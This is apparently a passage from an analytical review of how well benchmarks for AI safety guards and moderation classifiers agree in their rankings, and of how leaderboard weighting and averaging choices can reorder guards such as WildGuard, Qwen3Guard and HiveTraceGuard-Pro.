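WildGuard's F1 drops from 0.88 on BeaverTails to 0.53 on ToxicChat, but it ranks first on both, so someone choosing between these guards would pick it using either benchmark. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is more worrying because the model leads xGuard by 28 points on the WildGuard data but trails it by 18 on ToxicChat.

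Across all nine guards, the correlation between the WildGuard data and ToxicChat is 0.65. Leaving out the three ShieldGemma models reduces it to 0.03.

CourtGuard's ToxicChat results need particular caution because the samples are small and the guards judged responses, while the labels describe users' messages. The ranking also depends on the metric. xGuard has a higher F1 than gpt-oss-safeguard because it flags more responses, but its accuracy is lower (62% against 66%).

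Dropping the weakest guards usually lowers the correlation between any two benchmarks, because the remaining guards are closer in quality and small differences decide their order. Choosing which guards to drop after seeing the scores exaggerates this effect. But developers do much the same when they draw up a shortlist. They rule out the poor guards and then need a benchmark to rank the good ones, and those are the guards that the benchmarks rank differently.

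*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found a similar pattern when only the judge's instructions varied. It ranked six chatbots by how often a language model judged their responses harmful, using 12 versions of the judge's prompt. On average, two versions ordered about 94% of chatbot pairs the same way. The safest and least safe chatbots almost never changed places, and most reversals occurred in the middle of the ranking.

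### Evidence that rankings are stable

The best evidence that rankings do hold comes from Hu, who ranked five general-purpense language models as moderators by their combined macro-F1 on seven benchmarks. Hu then dropped each benchmark in turn and ranked the models again. The order stayed the same all seven times (a Spearman correlation of 1.0). It also stayed the same in every trial that used a random half of the items from each benchmark.

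This is reassuring about the combined ranking, but it does not mean that the individual benchmarks agree. Suppose one model leads another by g points on average over seven benchmarks and by h points on the benchmark that Hu drops. Its lead over the other six is:

(7g − h) / 6

Gemma-2-9B ranks first, with an average accuracy about three points higher than second-placed Qwen2.5-7B. Removing a single benchmark would reverse their order only if Gemma led on it by more than 22 points, seven times the average gap. Gemma's largest lead is 14 points, on a benchmark of moral judgments, and without that benchmark it is still ahead by about 1.5 points on average.

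Hu's error rates for each benchmark show differences that are lost in the averages. Each error rate in this table is the mean of the false-positive rate and the share of harmful items missed, so lower is better.

| Model | Average of seven | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 24.5% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 31% | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 30% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 50.5% | 12.5% |
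| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 39.5% | 48.5% |

The correlation between results on XSTest and BeaverTails is −0.10. Testing on XSTest alone would have made OLMo look like a good moderator, since it ranks second there, but it ranks last on BeaverTails, where it misses 94% of the harmful items.

Average accuracy in Hu's ranking also falls by 29 points from first to last, so the order would be hard to change. Dedicated guards often score much closer together. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard has the best average F1 over six benchmarks, at 84.91, with WildGuard just behind at 84.83. Repeating Hu's test on these two guards changes the winner in three of six cases. WildGuard leads by 1.3 points without ToxicChat, for example, and LLaDA-Guard leads by the same margin without the XSTest prompts.

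On agent-safety benchmarks, even the broad ranking of models may not hold. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 recent models on four such benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). There was little reason to expect agreement, because the benchmarks test behaviours as different as complying with harmful tasks and obeying hidden instructions. Moderation benchmarks are all meant to measure roughly the same thing, so disagreement among them is more of a problem.

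### How leaderboards combine benchmarks

A guardrail's rank on a leaderboard can depend as much on how the scores are combined as on the scores themselves. Averaging them gives each type of benchmark a weight, whether or not anyone chose that weight.

#### Equal weights and pooled texts

Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks guards by the average of their F1 scores on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. It weights the three equally so that ToxicChat, by far the largest, doesn't dominate. But this means XSTest accounts for a third of the score with only 450 of the 7,232 prompts, and each XSTest prompt has about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt. Two-thirds of the score comes from benchmarks whose makers wrote or generated the prompts as tests.

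Weighting the benchmarks by size could change which guardrail ranks first. With equal weights, WildGuard leads NemoGuard by 84.8 to 81.3 across the three benchmarks, using scores from Qwen Team's and Lek and colleagues' tables. With weights proportional to Artificial Analysis's prompt counts, NemoGuard leads by 77.7 to 76.5 because it does better on ToxicChat. The scores come from two different evaluations, so this is only an illustration. Equal weights suit a developer who worries as much about disguised attacks and needless refusals as about everyday messages, while weights based on prompt counts suit one whose users mostly send everyday messages.

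Another approach is to pool all the texts and calculate a single score, as Harsh and colleagues did with four datasets. The largest source then has the most influence, regardless of how informative it is. In GuardZoo, the merged benchmark from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Aegis 2.0 supplies 9,219 of the 32,460 items and OpenAI Moderation 1,679, so a guard's accuracy on Aegis 2.0 counts more than five times as much as its accuracy on OpenAI Moderation. Pooling also hides disagreements between sources, since readers no longer see a score for each one.

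#### GuardBench

Bassani and Sanchez (2024) assembled *GuardBench* at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre from 40 datasets, enough that no single dataset's quirks should decide the result. They also found that a general-purpose model of similar size could compete with dedicated guards without special training.

A public leaderboard followed in 2025. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places, and the best four scored about 85% or 86%. IBM has an interest in this result, but Bassani and Sanchez designed the benchmark before IBM released those models. IBM's developers were also pleased with the non-English scores, because they had trained Granite Guardian only on English data.

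The overall ranking is based on the average of six F1 scores: English prompts, English responses, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Non-English prompts carry two-thirds of the weight, and responses carry a sixth. MD-Judge does well in English but badly in the other four languages, so it ranks eleventh overall but would rank fifth on the two English scores alone. Each of the six scores pools many datasets, so a developer can't use them to find out whether a guardrail did better on user logs or on generated prompts.

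#### The 35-guard suite

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports the widest recent comparison, covering 35 guards and 44 datasets in 19 groups. A guard's score on a dataset with both harmful and harmless texts is the harmonic mean of recall and specificity, so the proportion of harmful texts doesn't affect it. On attack-only datasets, the score is recall. The paper takes the harmonic mean of the dataset scores in each group, then the geometric mean of the 19 group scores.

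HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third across all 19 benchmark groups, but its developers built three of those groups and used them while developing it. On the 16 public groups, the paper reports that it ranks fifth. In the full ranking, it scores 0.7432 and the fourth-placed guard scores 0.7420. Each guard was tested only once, so those two are effectively tied.

The choice of average has a larger effect. The paper publishes all 19 group scores for seven guards, so their ordinary averages can also be calculated. The ranks in brackets cover only these seven guards.

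| Guard | Geometric mean | Ordinary average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.764 (1) | 0.810 (1) |
| SingGuard 2B | 0.755 (2) | 0.777 (4) |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 0.743 (3) | 0.763 (6) |
| Shieldstral 3B | 0.742 (4) | 0.784 (3) |
| OpenGuardrails 15B | 0.738 (5) | 0.758 (7) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.726 (6) | 0.790 (2) |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 0.720 (7) | 0.769 (5) |

The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.32, even though they summarise the same scores. YuFeng-XGuard 8B is first in both, but Qwen3Guard moves from sixth to second and HiveTraceGuard-Pro from third to sixth.

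A geometric mean falls sharply when any score is very low. This makes sense if a serious weakness anywhere would make a guard unusable, because an ordinary average lets good results elsewhere make up for it. Here, though, a single group strongly influences the result. Qwen3Guard scores 0.108 on RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro scores 0.326. If Qwen3Guard had also scored 0.326, its geometric mean would have been 0.769, the highest of all 35 guards.

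That low score may be weak evidence of how Qwen3Guard would behave in use. All the guards in the table score below 0.44 on RTP-LX, and the typical guard in the suite wrongly flags about 90% of its harmless Russian responses. Only 26 of the 999 items in RTP-LX's English response set are harmless, so one extra false alarm raises a guard's false-positive rate by almost four percentage points. The group's scores are combined with a harmonic mean, which magnifies the effect of a poor result on any one set. A few debatable labels among those 26 responses could therefore change which guard ranks first, even though the ranking uses more than 77,000 test items.
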